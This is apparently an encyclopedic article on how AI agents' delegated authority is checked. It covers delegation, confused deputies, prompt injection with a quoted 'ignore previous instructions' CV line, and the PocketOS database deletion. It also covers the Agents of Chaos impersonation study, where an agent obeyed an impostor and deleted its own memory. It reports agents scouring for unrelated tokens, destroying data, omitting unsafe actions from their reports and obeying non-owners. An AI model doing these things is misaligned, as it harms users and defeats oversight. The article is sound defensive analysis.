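# Identity-bound authority for AI agents: who an agent acts for, and what that allows it to do

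## Identity, delegation, and the difference between access and admissibility

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It can send an email, change a database record, pay an invoice or delete a file. A person or an organisation lends it the authority to do these things, usually by giving the program a token that other computer systems accept. Those systems will generally do whatever the token permits. Identity-bound authority means linking each of the agent's actions to whoever lent the authority, and using that link to limit which actions the agent may take as well as which systems it may enter.

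Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security and is decades older than language models. Much of it applies to agents unchanged, but problems arise with ideas that assume a programmer wrote the program's steps in advance.

### Principals, credentials and permissions

A principal is a person, organisation or program that can hold authority and to which an investigator can attribute actions. A single agent task usually involves several principals. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) arranges them in five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent that plans the task, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools or services at the end of the chain. In this scheme, legitimate authority starts with the user, and every later action should trace back to authority the user delegated. The layers can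 conflict. For example, a user may ask for something the deploying organisation prohibits, or the organisation may expose tools that that user has no right to use.

Authentication establishes who a principal is, and authorization decides whether that principal may do what it is asking to do. The authorization question has more parts than usual when the principal is an agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, frames it roughly as whether this agent may perform this action, for this person or organisation, now. To answer it, the service needs to confirm that the software is the client it claims to be. It also needs to know which user the software is acting for and what that user meant to delegate.

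A credential is data, such as a token or key, that proves an identity or a permission to a computer system. Different kinds of credential prove different things. An API key is a secret string that works for anyone who has it, so the service receiving it cannot tell the intended agent from a thief who copied the key, or tell whether the agent is following a stranger's instructions. OAuth, the common standard for letting one application act on a user's account at another, issues tokens with a scope, meaning the resources, operations and conditions that the grant covers. Scopes are typically coarse. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as `email.send` covers sending mail in general and doesn't specify the recipient or the task. A workload identity, which cloud platforms issue to running software, proves which program is calling but not whom it is acting for.

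Access control decides whether a principal may use a resource or a type of operation. Nearly all of it is based on the access matrix, which Park and Sandhu summarised in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004). The matrix is a grid with a row for every user or program and a column for every file or other object. Each cell lists what that user or program may do with that object, such as read it or write to it. Real systems store this information in lists or tokens rather than in a grid. A right in the matrix exists whether or not anyone is using it, and it permits the same access repeatedly until somebody revokes it.

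Large organisations cannot set permissions individually for every requester and resource, so they use shortcuts. Under role-based access control (RBAC), an administrator attaches permissions to a named function, such as invoice reviewer, and assigns people or programs to that role. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) bases each decision on properties of the requester, the resource, the operation and the surroundings, so a rule can require that the request come during office hours, or that the document belong to the requester's department.

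The usual advice is least privilege, which means giving a principal no more authority than its task needs. For an agent, what the task needs depends on how the agent decides to do it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research from 2024 to 2026, compares two plans for writing the same report. One processes the approved records locally. The other pulls a broader dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it requests, so a tool that only removes unneeded permissions would approve them all, even though the local plan does the job with less disclosure. Zhou and Zhang therefore propose that the planner first look for a plan π, among those good enough for the user's purpose, such that A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and G is the set the user has already granted. If no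 such plan exists, the agent can ask for more, and the user can see what the extra access would make possible.

### Delegation and impersonation

Suppose an employee called Dana asks an agent to correct a customer's address. If the agent logs in with Dana's credential, it is impersonating Dana, and the database log will read "Dana changed record 4127". With delegation, the agent uses its own credential, which also names Dana, so the log can read "Agent 12, acting for Dana, changed record 4127".

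*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. When A impersonates B, A has B's rights within some defined context, and the receiving service cannot distinguish A from B in that context. Impersonation in this technical sense involves no fraud, and Dana may have handed over her credential deliberately. Under delegation, A keeps a separate identity, and everyone involved understands that A is acting as B's representative. A delegation token typically carries information about both A and B.

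The distinction between impersonation and delegation concerns attribution. Switching from an impersonation token to a delegation token changes what an investigator can find out afterwards, but does not by itself reduce what the agent can do. The standard allows an impersonation token to have a narrow scope, a short life or a single use, and an organisation can issue a delegation token that permits far too much.

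South reports that services often log an agent's call on a user's behalf exactly as they log the user's own. After a damaging change, an investigator then cannot tell from the log whether Dana or the agent made it. If the credential carries both identities, the software that checks the request can record who authorized the access and which instance of the agent used it. Standards bodies have the components for this but have not agreed on how to combine them. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an April draft, notes that existing specifications define no consistent way to represent the delegated actor across the common kinds of token.

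Even a perfect delegation log has limited evidence of intent. It can show that Agent 12 changed the record with authority from Dana, but not whether she wanted that change, unless someone also recorded her request.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

A program can hold proper authority and use it for the wrong party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler (a program that translates source code) had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output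 overwrote the billing records.

Every check in this story worked. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to specify which one it was using for each file. He also considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files and would hold more later. It could refuse to write to the directory at all, but some users had legitimate reasons to use it. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, and then found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy's own answer was capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both name a resource and grant authority over it.

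A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Language models are unusually easy to trick. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that steers it as if it were an instruction from its principal. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A recruitment system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview, and the model may comply.

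The comparison in the title is with an older attack, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this attack entirely by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never executes the text. David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection, because a model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no internal boundary between instructions and data. Developers can make attacks harder by marking which passages are data and training models to give them less weight, but he doubts this will ever make attacks impossible. He calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

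If he is right, the protection has to sit outside the model. He passes on one rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is appealingly simple, but an assistant that reads mail from strangers could then do little about it, and many people want an assistant so that it can act on their mail. Surapani and colleagues draw a more general conclusion. They treat prompt injection as a way to bypass authorization, in which instructions in untrusted text are carried out with the user's authority. They would therefore treat any model output as a request for authorization and never as the decision. An enforcement point, which is software outside the model, would decide by checking each action and blocking those it doesn't allow. It is harder to settle what this software should check for than where to put it.

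### The message to Bob

In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send a particular summary, S, to a partner called Alice. The system correctly records the content S and the recipient Alice in its policy. But when it gives the agent a credential for the mail service, it reduces the policy to a generic permission to send mail. The agent then submits a message to Bob. The mail service checks that the credential is genuine and covers sending mail, then delivers the message, even though the user never allowed any message to Bob.

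Elsewhere in the survey, the agent retrieves a document containing an instruction to copy Bob in, and gets Alice's contact details from a trusted directory. Both texts are relevant to the task. The directory helps the agent carry out a choice the user has already made, but copying Bob in would be a new disclosure that only the user, or someone the user has appointed, could approve. The service can't detect this difference by checking the generic mail permission.

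An ordinary permission check can be written as Perm(p, r, o), where p is the principal, r the resource and o the type of operation. If an agent is allowed to send mail, Perm(agent, mail, send) is true whoever the recipient is. Admissibility control decides whether a particular action may take effect in the current situation. It can be written as a predicate Adm(s, a), where a is the complete action, including its content and recipient, and s is the current state, which covers what the user has granted, what has already happened and any other fact that matters to the decision. The agent's mail credential can therefore remain valid while Adm(s, a) is false for a particular email.

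| Proposed action and situation | Perm(agent, mail, send) | Adm(s, a) |
|---|---|---|
| Send S to Alice | true | true |
| Send S to Bob | true | false |
| Send a different document to Alice | true | false |
| Send S to Alice after the user has withdrawn the grant | true | false |

Bob's case depends on the details of the action, so an administrator could catch it with a narrower entry in the permission table, such as "may send S to Alice". With the withdrawn grant, the action is identical to the one the user allowed and only the state s has changed, so a table that ignores s will keep returning the old answer until someone edits it. In practice the two problems are hard to separate, since nobody can list in advance every message an agent might compose, or edit a table as fast as the facts change. But ABAC already considers some surrounding facts, and a well-maintained table with narrow entries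 would stop many of the actions that an admissibility check would. Access and admissibility differ in how much the check considers, and the line between them is less sharp than the two words suggest.

Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as an inclusion, α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧, rather than in the Adm notation. Here P is the policy the user approved, M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it, and E gives the effects those controls let through. The function α translates concrete effects, such as a mail transmission, back into the terms of the policy, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy allows. Delivery to Bob falls outside ⟦P⟧, so the implementation has failed even though the credential is valid. An implementation may block some things the policy permits, though this makes it less useful, but it may not let through anything the policy forbids.

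Checking this requires knowing what a tool does. Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", which explicitly describe what data an operation may read or send, who may receive it, and what changes the operation may make elsewhere. A contract that omits an effect will let unauthorized actions through. Contracts also become outdated when tools change. If a developer makes a tool forward data to an outside service, the tool has a new effect even though its name and arguments are the same.

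### Competing definitions of admissibility

The word "admissible" has no settled meaning in the literature. The notation Adm(s, a) follows Fernandez (2026), who defines admissibility in *Atomic Decision Boundaries* by the state at the moment the action takes effect. Writing to a file may be admissible when the agent asks and inadmissible a second later, because another process has locked the file. Fernandez proves that a system that decides and acts in separate steps cannot guarantee admissibility if other processes can change the state in between. A companion paper, *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), adds that the state must include history. An agent's fiftieth request in a minute may look the same as its first, so a check that examines each request alone has no basis for refusing the fiftieth.

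*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines admissible actions as those that satisfy every fixed rule and whose estimated risk stays under a ceiling that depends on the security profile in force. The rules cover identity, tools, data, budget, human approval and audit evidence, and they require an expensive run to produce some usable output. An action that follows every rule can still be inadmissible because it is too risky, and a low risk score does not excuse breaking a rule. In the paper's evaluation, the system intervened on 94.8% of policy-violating events, and agents still completed 86.9% of tasks.

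In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, Wang (2026) argues that admissibility depends on both what an action is and which boundary it crosses. Wang's system attaches a set of facts to each action: whether the destination is public, who owns it, whose account the agent is using, whether the payload is sensitive, and whether anyone can reverse the result. Publishing a page to an internal site may take nearly the same commands as publishing it to the open web, but the system would route the two actions differently.

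One could include all of this in s, since a risk estimate, a request count and the ownership of an email address are all facts about the situation. Adm(s, a) is therefore general enough to cover every version. The remaining disagreement is about what information the enforcement point needs in practice. Suppose Alice leaves the partner company and her mail now forwards to a personal account. Wang's check routinely covers who owns the destination. Fernandez's definition would catch the change only if the predicate's writer had included ownership, though it would then require the facts to be current when the message leaves. Any of these checks can also fail because of bad information. Tripathi and colleagues separate the chance that the system decides wrongly on correct facts from the chance that its facts are wrong, through a misclassified document or an outdated tool description. Their formal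 guarantees cover only the decision.

None of the definitions determines which actions are admissible. Sending S to Bob is inadmissible because the user chose Alice, and that fact has to come from the user. Fernandez takes Adm as given, and Tripathi and colleagues state that their results hold relative to the encoded policy, which may be incomplete. If someone grants authority carelessly, even a precise check against that grant will let careless actions through.

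### Usage control, and what agents change

The idea that permission should depend on circumstances, and can lapse partway through use, is at least twenty years old. Park and Sandhu published a first version of their usage-control model in 2002 and a fuller one in 2004. They observed that classic access control checks permission before access begins but not during it. Their model bases the decision on authorizations, which concern the user and the object; obligations, which are things someone must do to get access; and conditions in the environment. The system can evaluate these before or during use. Use can also change the facts that determine the next decision. For example, buying an e-book reduces the balance the buyer needs for another. *Formal Model and Policy Specification of Usage Control*, by Zhang, Parisi-Presicce and colleagues, later gave the model a formal logic built on sequences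 of system states.

Readers who know the usage-control work will recognise much of what the 2026 papers call admissibility, including Adm(s, a). But the older model was motivated in large part by digital rights management, where publishers wanted some say over what customers did with files after downloading them. Park and Sandhu also left delegation for later work, so the core model doesn't address whose behalf a program is acting on, which is the question that causes the most difficulty with agents.

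Unlike conventional software, an agent chooses its next step at run time, from text that mixes its principal's instructions with other people's documents. Zhou and Zhang note that in a conventional distributed system, the code fixes which components call which, and the control logic is separate from untrusted data. An e-book reader, for example, can open, print or copy, and someone writing a policy for it can consider each action in turn. With an agent, the plan is often incomplete when the user grants authority, because the agent has yet to discover which files or services it will need. The grant has to allow for that discovery and still limit what the agent does afterward. A sub-agent may also carry on with its part of the work after the main agent has changed the plan.

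The grant of authority has also become harder to interpret. South contrasts a click on a button, which leaves a clear record of what the user meant to allow, with the instructions people give agents, such as a scanned invoice with a voice command or a long email thread with a request on top. The agent has to work out from this material both what its principal wants and how far its own authority extends, so it often interprets the limits that are supposed to bind it.

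## The PocketOS deletion: a valid token and an action nobody asked for

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. No attacker was involved, and nobody had asked for a deletion. The agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship model at the time.

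There are two first-hand accounts of the deletion. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab soon gave the account from Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both print the same command, but they differ on how narrowly a Railway token's permissions could be limited and on what happened to the backups.

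### From a staging task to a production volume

By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a unit of disk storage on Railway. It needed an API token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom web domains. The agent used it in a single web request that called `volumeDelete` with the ID of a volume that held production data. Railway's API ran the deletion at once, without requiring confirmation, and it took nine seconds.

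The evidence for why the agent did this is weaker. When Crane asked it afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. Crane calls this a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised some scepticism about the chatbot's details about itself. That advice is right, because a model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation, which may not match what produced the action. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how the ID of a production volume came up in a staging job.

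The deletion almost certainly happened on Friday 24 April. Crane says it happened on a Friday afternoon and calls 23 April the day before. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", with no limits by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access: an account token reaches everything the customer has, a workspace token reaches one workspace, a project token reaches one project or one environment within it, and OAuth allows more detailed permissions. Crane had an account token, and Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. So Crane was wrong that nobody could limit a token to an environment. He seems to have been right about operations, at least for the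 first three levels, which limit where a token works but not what it can do there.

Crane reported that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data, so they were deleted too, and that the newest one he could recover was three months old. He restored from it and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer. He reports that Railway recovered the database with all its data, but doesn't specify which copy it used. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* adds that Crane later confirmed the recovery. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident record with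 an AI-generated summary, lists the loss of all backups and significant data, which fits Crane's first post better than the eventual outcome.

Railway's dashboard already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours so customers could undo them. After the incident, Railway extended the delay to its API and to the backups, and promised to make each token's access level clearer.

### What Railway could check

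| Question about the request | Could the API answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is the token genuine? | Yes |
| Does the token cover deleting this volume? | Yes, it covered the whole account |
| Is the caller the program Crane made the token for? | No, any program holding the token could use it |
| Did anyone ask for this deletion? | No |
| What task was the caller doing, and in which environment? | No |

Abdelwahab comments that the API treated the request as it would have treated one from a deployment script. In the notation of the previous section, Perm was true for deleting the volume. Adm was false on any sensible reading, since Crane had given the agent a staging job and no permission to delete production data, but the request included none of that information. Railway presumably had a record of which environment the volume belonged to, but it had no record of which environment the agent was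 supposed to be working in, so it could not compare the two.

### Which controls would have stopped it

A separate identity for the agent would not have been enough to prevent the deletion. Railway accepted Crane's token from any caller, so an agent with its own credential could still have used the token it found. Tokens that name both the user and the agent would have given a clearer log, but only for requests made with those tokens. The log may not have improved much since then. In the sample session on Railway's setup page for coding agents, the agent reports that it is "signed in as you".

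If the token had been limited to domain management, the API would have refused the `volumeDelete` call. This is the clearest case of the five. Choosing one of Railway's narrower levels might not have been enough, though. If the domains belonged to production services, a token for the production environment would have covered the job Crane had in mind and might still have allowed the agent to delete the volume. Even with a domain-only token, the agent could have taken customers' websites offline by removing their domains, and the limit would not have applied to any broader token elsewhere on the machine.

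A rule restricting the agent to staging would also have stopped the deletion, if software outside the model had enforced it. Bounded Agents proposes controls of this kind, with limits based on role, task and earlier actions. The check would have to be somewhere the agent could not bypass. This agent sent its request straight to Railway from the command line, so a check on Cursor's built-in tools alone might have missed it. The check would also need a reliable record of which resources are production, because agents get this wrong. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported a similar case in July, when Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database. Backups saved only part of the data.

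Delayed deletion would have let the request through and still prevented most of the harm. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour window would have been more than long enough, although the database might have been offline until someone restored it. A delay is attractive because it requires no information about the caller or the task. It works only where the service can hold an action back, so it would not help with a leaked password or an email that has already been sent.

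Crane wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, and his suggestions include a text message and typing the volume's name. An agent could type the name as easily as he could, so the protection comes from using a separate channel. A text to his phone asking whether to delete a production volume would very probably have saved the database.

A permission prompt in the middle of a coding session is much weaker. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own systems, so they had less to lose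 than Crane did. Anthropic was also arguing for its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so people do seem to read some requests properly.

An automated check of this kind might have stopped the PocketOS agent before it reached the deletion. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that, after an authentication error, began searching configuration files for other tokens, which the check is designed to block. On 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but treated the user's words as permission for more than they covered. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval prompts don't keep people safe, but points out that the 89% figure still lets 11% of dangerous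 commands through.

### A permissions failure or an agent failure

Crane puts most of the blame on the two vendors. He argues that instructions in a prompt are only advice to a model, and that enforcement belongs in the API, the token system and the code that handles deletions. On this view, any faulty script could have exposed the same weakness. The argument is strong, because a narrower token or a delay before deletion would have protected PocketOS whatever the agent's reasons were. Railway added the delay within days.

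But a faulty script does not usually search the disk for another key. The domain token was in a file unrelated to the staging job. That would have been enough to keep it from a program that uses only the credentials its author supplies, but this agent searched for others. Anthropic counts this as misbehaviour. Its auto-mode article distinguishes "overeager" actions, such as using a credential the agent happened to find, from honest mistakes about what a resource affects. The PocketOS agent was overeager when it used the token and, if its own explanation is accurate, made an honest mistake when it assumed that the volume belonged to staging.

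Anthropic had seen Opus 4.6 do this before. According to the model's system card, a report on its testing, an internal user asked for a change on GitHub when the model was not logged in, and it found and used an access token that it recognized as someone else's. In another case, it found a Slack token and posted in a public channel from its user's account. Anthropic also rated Opus 4.6 as more careful than its predecessor about destructive actions in coding tests, including deleting data volumes. In tests of impossible tasks in a graphical interface, the model often improvised unapproved workarounds, even when its instructions discouraged them.

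The PocketOS agent also had written instructions, in Cursor's system prompt and in PocketOS's own project rules. The rule the agent quoted afterwards prohibits destructive git commands (git is a standard tool for tracking changes to code) unless the user asks for them. It does not mention deleting storage through an API, so the agent would have had to apply it by analogy.

Treating the deletion as a permissions problem is the better guide to preventing this particular loss. Preventing the next one this way is harder, because a developer's machine may hold many tokens and somebody would have to narrow the permissions on all of them. Training can also reduce the risk that an agent takes a destructive action nobody asked for. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's results for its later Mythos Preview model, gives a failure rate of 0.8% on a test of destructive production actions,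 down from 25.0% for Opus 4.5. But an agent that makes thousands of requests can still do serious damage at 0.8%.

### How often agents overstep without an attacker

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. It gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file, and then introduced an ordinary error, such as a missing file, a denied permission or a web page that failed to load. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (64.9%), the agent took at least one action graded as unsafe at medium or high severity. The agents' final reports left out about half of these actions. Among 406 successful runs without an error, the same grading found one medium-severity action and none of high severity, so the errors account for nearly all of the unsafe actions.

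The 64.9% includes behaviour less serious than the PocketOS deletion, such as scouring a website for a missing file, falsely reporting success, and advising the user to loosen file permissions. Some runs came much closer to the deletion. In one, an agent without permission to read a file searched the machine, found that it could obtain administrator rights, and used them to print the system's stored settings. This exposed the protected value it wanted, along with the researchers' OpenAI key. The test made this easier by allowing administrator access without a password. In a smaller trial of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, 53 of 80 runs contained unsafe behaviour, though half of the 80 used a mode that tells the agent to keep going until it reaches its goal.

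Agents also overstep when nothing has gone wrong. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, which cites the PocketOS deletion, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents on 500 harmless tasks such as tidying a folder. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what the user had authorised, but its rate of overstepping rose to 17.1% when the researchers removed only that passage. This suggests that clear limits in a prompt help, although PocketOS's rules, which were general and did not list what the staging job allowed, failed to prevent the deletion. The software around the model also mattered. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three agents.

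*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, found overstepping in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. Its method deliberately devotes more runs to scenarios that cause trouble, so this rate is higher than a user should expect in ordinary work. The choice of agent software again explained more of the variation than the model did, 56% against 21%. But this time OpenHands running the model GLM-5 had the highest rate, 57.2%. The follow-up used different scenarios and counted files that the agent added without being asked, which may explain the reversal. A company choosing agent software for its safety should therefore not rely on either ranking alone.

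## The Agents of Chaos experiment: can an agent tell who its owner is?

The PocketOS agent was working for a known customer and did something he had not asked for. An agent that many people can message has another problem, because some requests come from people with no authority over it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes two weeks in which researchers tried to mislead such agents.

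### Six agents and twenty testers

The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat accounts, tools, scheduled tasks and a memory kept in text files. Four of them (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6, the model the PocketOS agent also used. Each agent had its own virtual machine with unrestricted command-line access, and communicated through email and the chat platform Discord. Each could edit any file in its workspace, including its own operating instructions.

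Twenty AI researchers took part and were encouraged to break things. The study defined an agent's owner as the person who set it up, controlled the machine it ran on, and could change or revoke its permissions. Everyone else who dealt with the agent was a non-owner. Ownership therefore depended on who controlled the machine, but the agents' only information about it came from the text of their instructions.

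### Requests from non-owners

The agents Doug and Mira belonged to a researcher called Andy. When a non-owner asked them to list files, run commands and transfer data, they did most of it, including tasks of no use to Andy. Another tester blamed the agent Ash for a privacy breach, said time was short, and asked for a table of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records, mostly unrelated to the tester, and then the full text of nine messages.

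The agents did refuse some requests, usually ones that looked suspicious. Jarvis would not give a non-owner the social security number in an email, but disclosed it when the same person asked for the whole email. The agents seem to have considered how harmful a request looked more than who was making it. Their judgement also varied, even between agents running on the same model. When a non-owner asked both Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied.

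Asking for confirmation did not help when the agent asked the wrong person. A non-owner wanted Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its email account, checked that the non-owner wanted this, and went ahead. The reset wiped Ash's local email setup but left the message on the provider's server. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a paper on how people approve agents' actions, points out that both confirmations came from the non-owner who made the request. Ash's owner, Chris, learned of it afterwards and had to reinstall the email software.

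### The impostor in a new channel

In the impersonation case, a tester who was not Ash's owner pressed it for information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The tester then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. But every Discord account also has a permanent user ID. Ash checked the ID, saw that this was not Chris, and refused again.

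The tester next opened a private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". This time Ash accepted the impostor as its owner because of the name and the tone of the messages. It agreed to a system shutdown and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. It also let the impostor rename it and reassign administrative access, which changed whom it would obey afterwards. In a later test, a researcher used the same impersonation to report a made-up emergency, and Ash emailed false accusations about a named person to its whole contact list.

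In the opposite case, a tester emailed Doug and Mira claiming to be the "real" Andy and saying that a thief had taken over his Discord account. Both agents correctly refused to believe this, but they checked by asking the Discord account. Andy replied that he was still himself, which a thief would also have said. The tester offered other proof, such as a photograph, and Doug objected that the sender was choosing what counted as evidence. This reasoning was sound, but it would have left an owner who really was locked out with no way to regain control.

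### What the model could see

The impostor had the same Discord ID in both channels. In the first channel, Ash's context (the text the model reads before it responds) included the earlier conversation, so Ash could connect the new name with the account that had been making suspicious requests. The private channel had none of that history. Discord still reliably recorded which account was writing, but Ash did not check that record against anything that identified Chris. Ash inferred who its principal was from the text it had, including a display name that anyone can set.

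Shapira and colleagues attribute failures like this to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a coherent representation of whom the agent serves, who else its actions affect, and what it owes each of them. Without one, they argue, agents tend to satisfy whoever is speaking most urgently, recently or coercively. They also trace the problem to the missing boundary between instructions and data, which David C described.

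Models can still recognise a crude forgery. In another of the study's tests, an agent rejected more than 14 variations of fake administrator tags and similar tricks. But the message in the private channel had no visible flaw, so a more suspicious agent given the same text could only have refused to act or asked for proof.

One fix is to put the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions. Shapira and colleagues expect this to help within Discord, but less so for an agent that works across several services, some of which may have no stable ID to check. The fix would also rely on the model to compare the sender's ID with the owner's. And since Ash could edit its own instructions, an attacker it once mistook for its owner could have the ID replaced.

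### How often this happens

One successful attack is enough to show that a weakness exists, but the study was not designed to measure how often agents fail in these ways. Several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one found the new-channel method. The team did not record every failed attempt, so a success rate can't be calculated. The cases also don't support a comparison between the two models. The researcher who succeeded impersonated the owner of Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5. *ClawSafety* (2026), a benchmark for similar agents, describes open-ended testing as a way to find types of failure and controlled experiments as a complementary way to measure their rates.

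*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) adapted eight attack scenarios from the study and ran each one five times on 15 models, most of them newer. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight, but the problem persists in other newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each refused four, and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused three. A model failed a scenario if it made the dangerous tool call even once in the five runs, so these results overstate how often a single attempt would succeed. In a separate test of six models, one made the dangerous call in a reconstruction of the impersonation case, and two did so when a non-owner simply asked.

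### Establishing the principal outside the model

If the model can't reliably tell who is asking, other software should establish this and record it where the model can't change it. Kodathala's system does this with a gateway, a separate server between the agent and its tools:

1. The user's software signs each message with a secret key. The signature covers the user, the session, the content, the time and a number that works only once.
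2. The gateway checks the signature, rejects old or repeated messages, and records who the session's user is.
3. When the model requests a tool, the agent software must cite the latest verified message.
4. The gateway looks up that user's role and checks the tool and its arguments against a policy that the agent can neither read nor edit.

Under this scheme, the tester posing as Chris could have used any display name but, without Chris's key, could not have sent a message that the gateway would accept as his.

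The gateway blocked every dangerous call from the 15 models. Kodathala acknowledges that this is unsurprising, since the policy denied those tools to non-owners and the test labelled the caller as a non-owner. A comparison across nine of the original cases is more informative. The full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked only the tool's arguments blocked four. The other five involved tools that an owner may use, so a policy that ignores the caller's identity must either allow the impostor to use them or block the owner too. Delegation tokens alone blocked none, but they are meant to work alongside a policy. For this comparison, Kodathala wrote simplified versions of the rival designs rather than running the original systems.

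Kodathala excludes the email reset from the nine, describing it as an owner's permitted but destructive act. But in the original case a non-owner asked for the reset, so checking the requester's identity could have prevented it.

Knowing who the user is does not stop prompt injection, because an injected tool call still has that user's authority. In a banking test of such attacks, the signatures made no difference. Any blocking came from a list of known payees, which also stopped a legitimate first payment to someone new. The gateway also cannot control tools that bypass it. When Kodathala left the agent software's own command-line and file tools switched on, the model used those and never called the gateway.

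*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) directly compares giving a model a rule as an instruction with enforcing that rule through an external check. The test web pages contained hidden text that urged a browser agent to approve access its task had never mentioned. With the rule given as an instruction to Claude Haiku 4.5, seven of ten attacks succeeded. Only one of ten succeeded on pages that labelled the parties and used the same vocabulary as the instruction. Testing on those pages alone would have made the instruction look much safer than it was. The external check gave the same result on both kinds of page, but it needed a reliable statement of what the user had authorised, sent through a channel the page could not write to.

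### When legitimate users disagree

Suppose two managers share an agent, and one tells it to publish a report today while the other tells it to wait. Both messages have valid signatures, and both managers have the right to give instructions about the report. Kodathala's gateway accepts only one user per session, which keeps the two from being confused. But if the managers use separate sessions, each instruction can pass its check, and the design doesn't specify which one the agent should follow.

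Leaving the decision to the model works only some of the time. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard chat format has a single "user" role, so messages from several people reach the model as labelled text inside that role. The researchers tested 26 models on conflicting requests, such as a chief executive ordering a project stopped while an engineer asks to continue it. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions with 94.2% accuracy when users agreed and 86.8% when they conflicted. GLM-5.3's accuracy fell less, from 94.2% to 91.2%.

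The researchers also gave four older models a registry of authenticated identities, roles and authority levels, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts. This is close to the proposal to pass the principal in as trusted data, except that the model still has to apply the registry and procedure itself.

| Model | Accuracy without registry | Accuracy with registry | 95% interval for the change, in points |
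|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.7% | 68.0% | −9.7 to −1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.9% | 81.4% | −0.8 to +7.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.5% | 45.5% | −9.0 to +1.2 |
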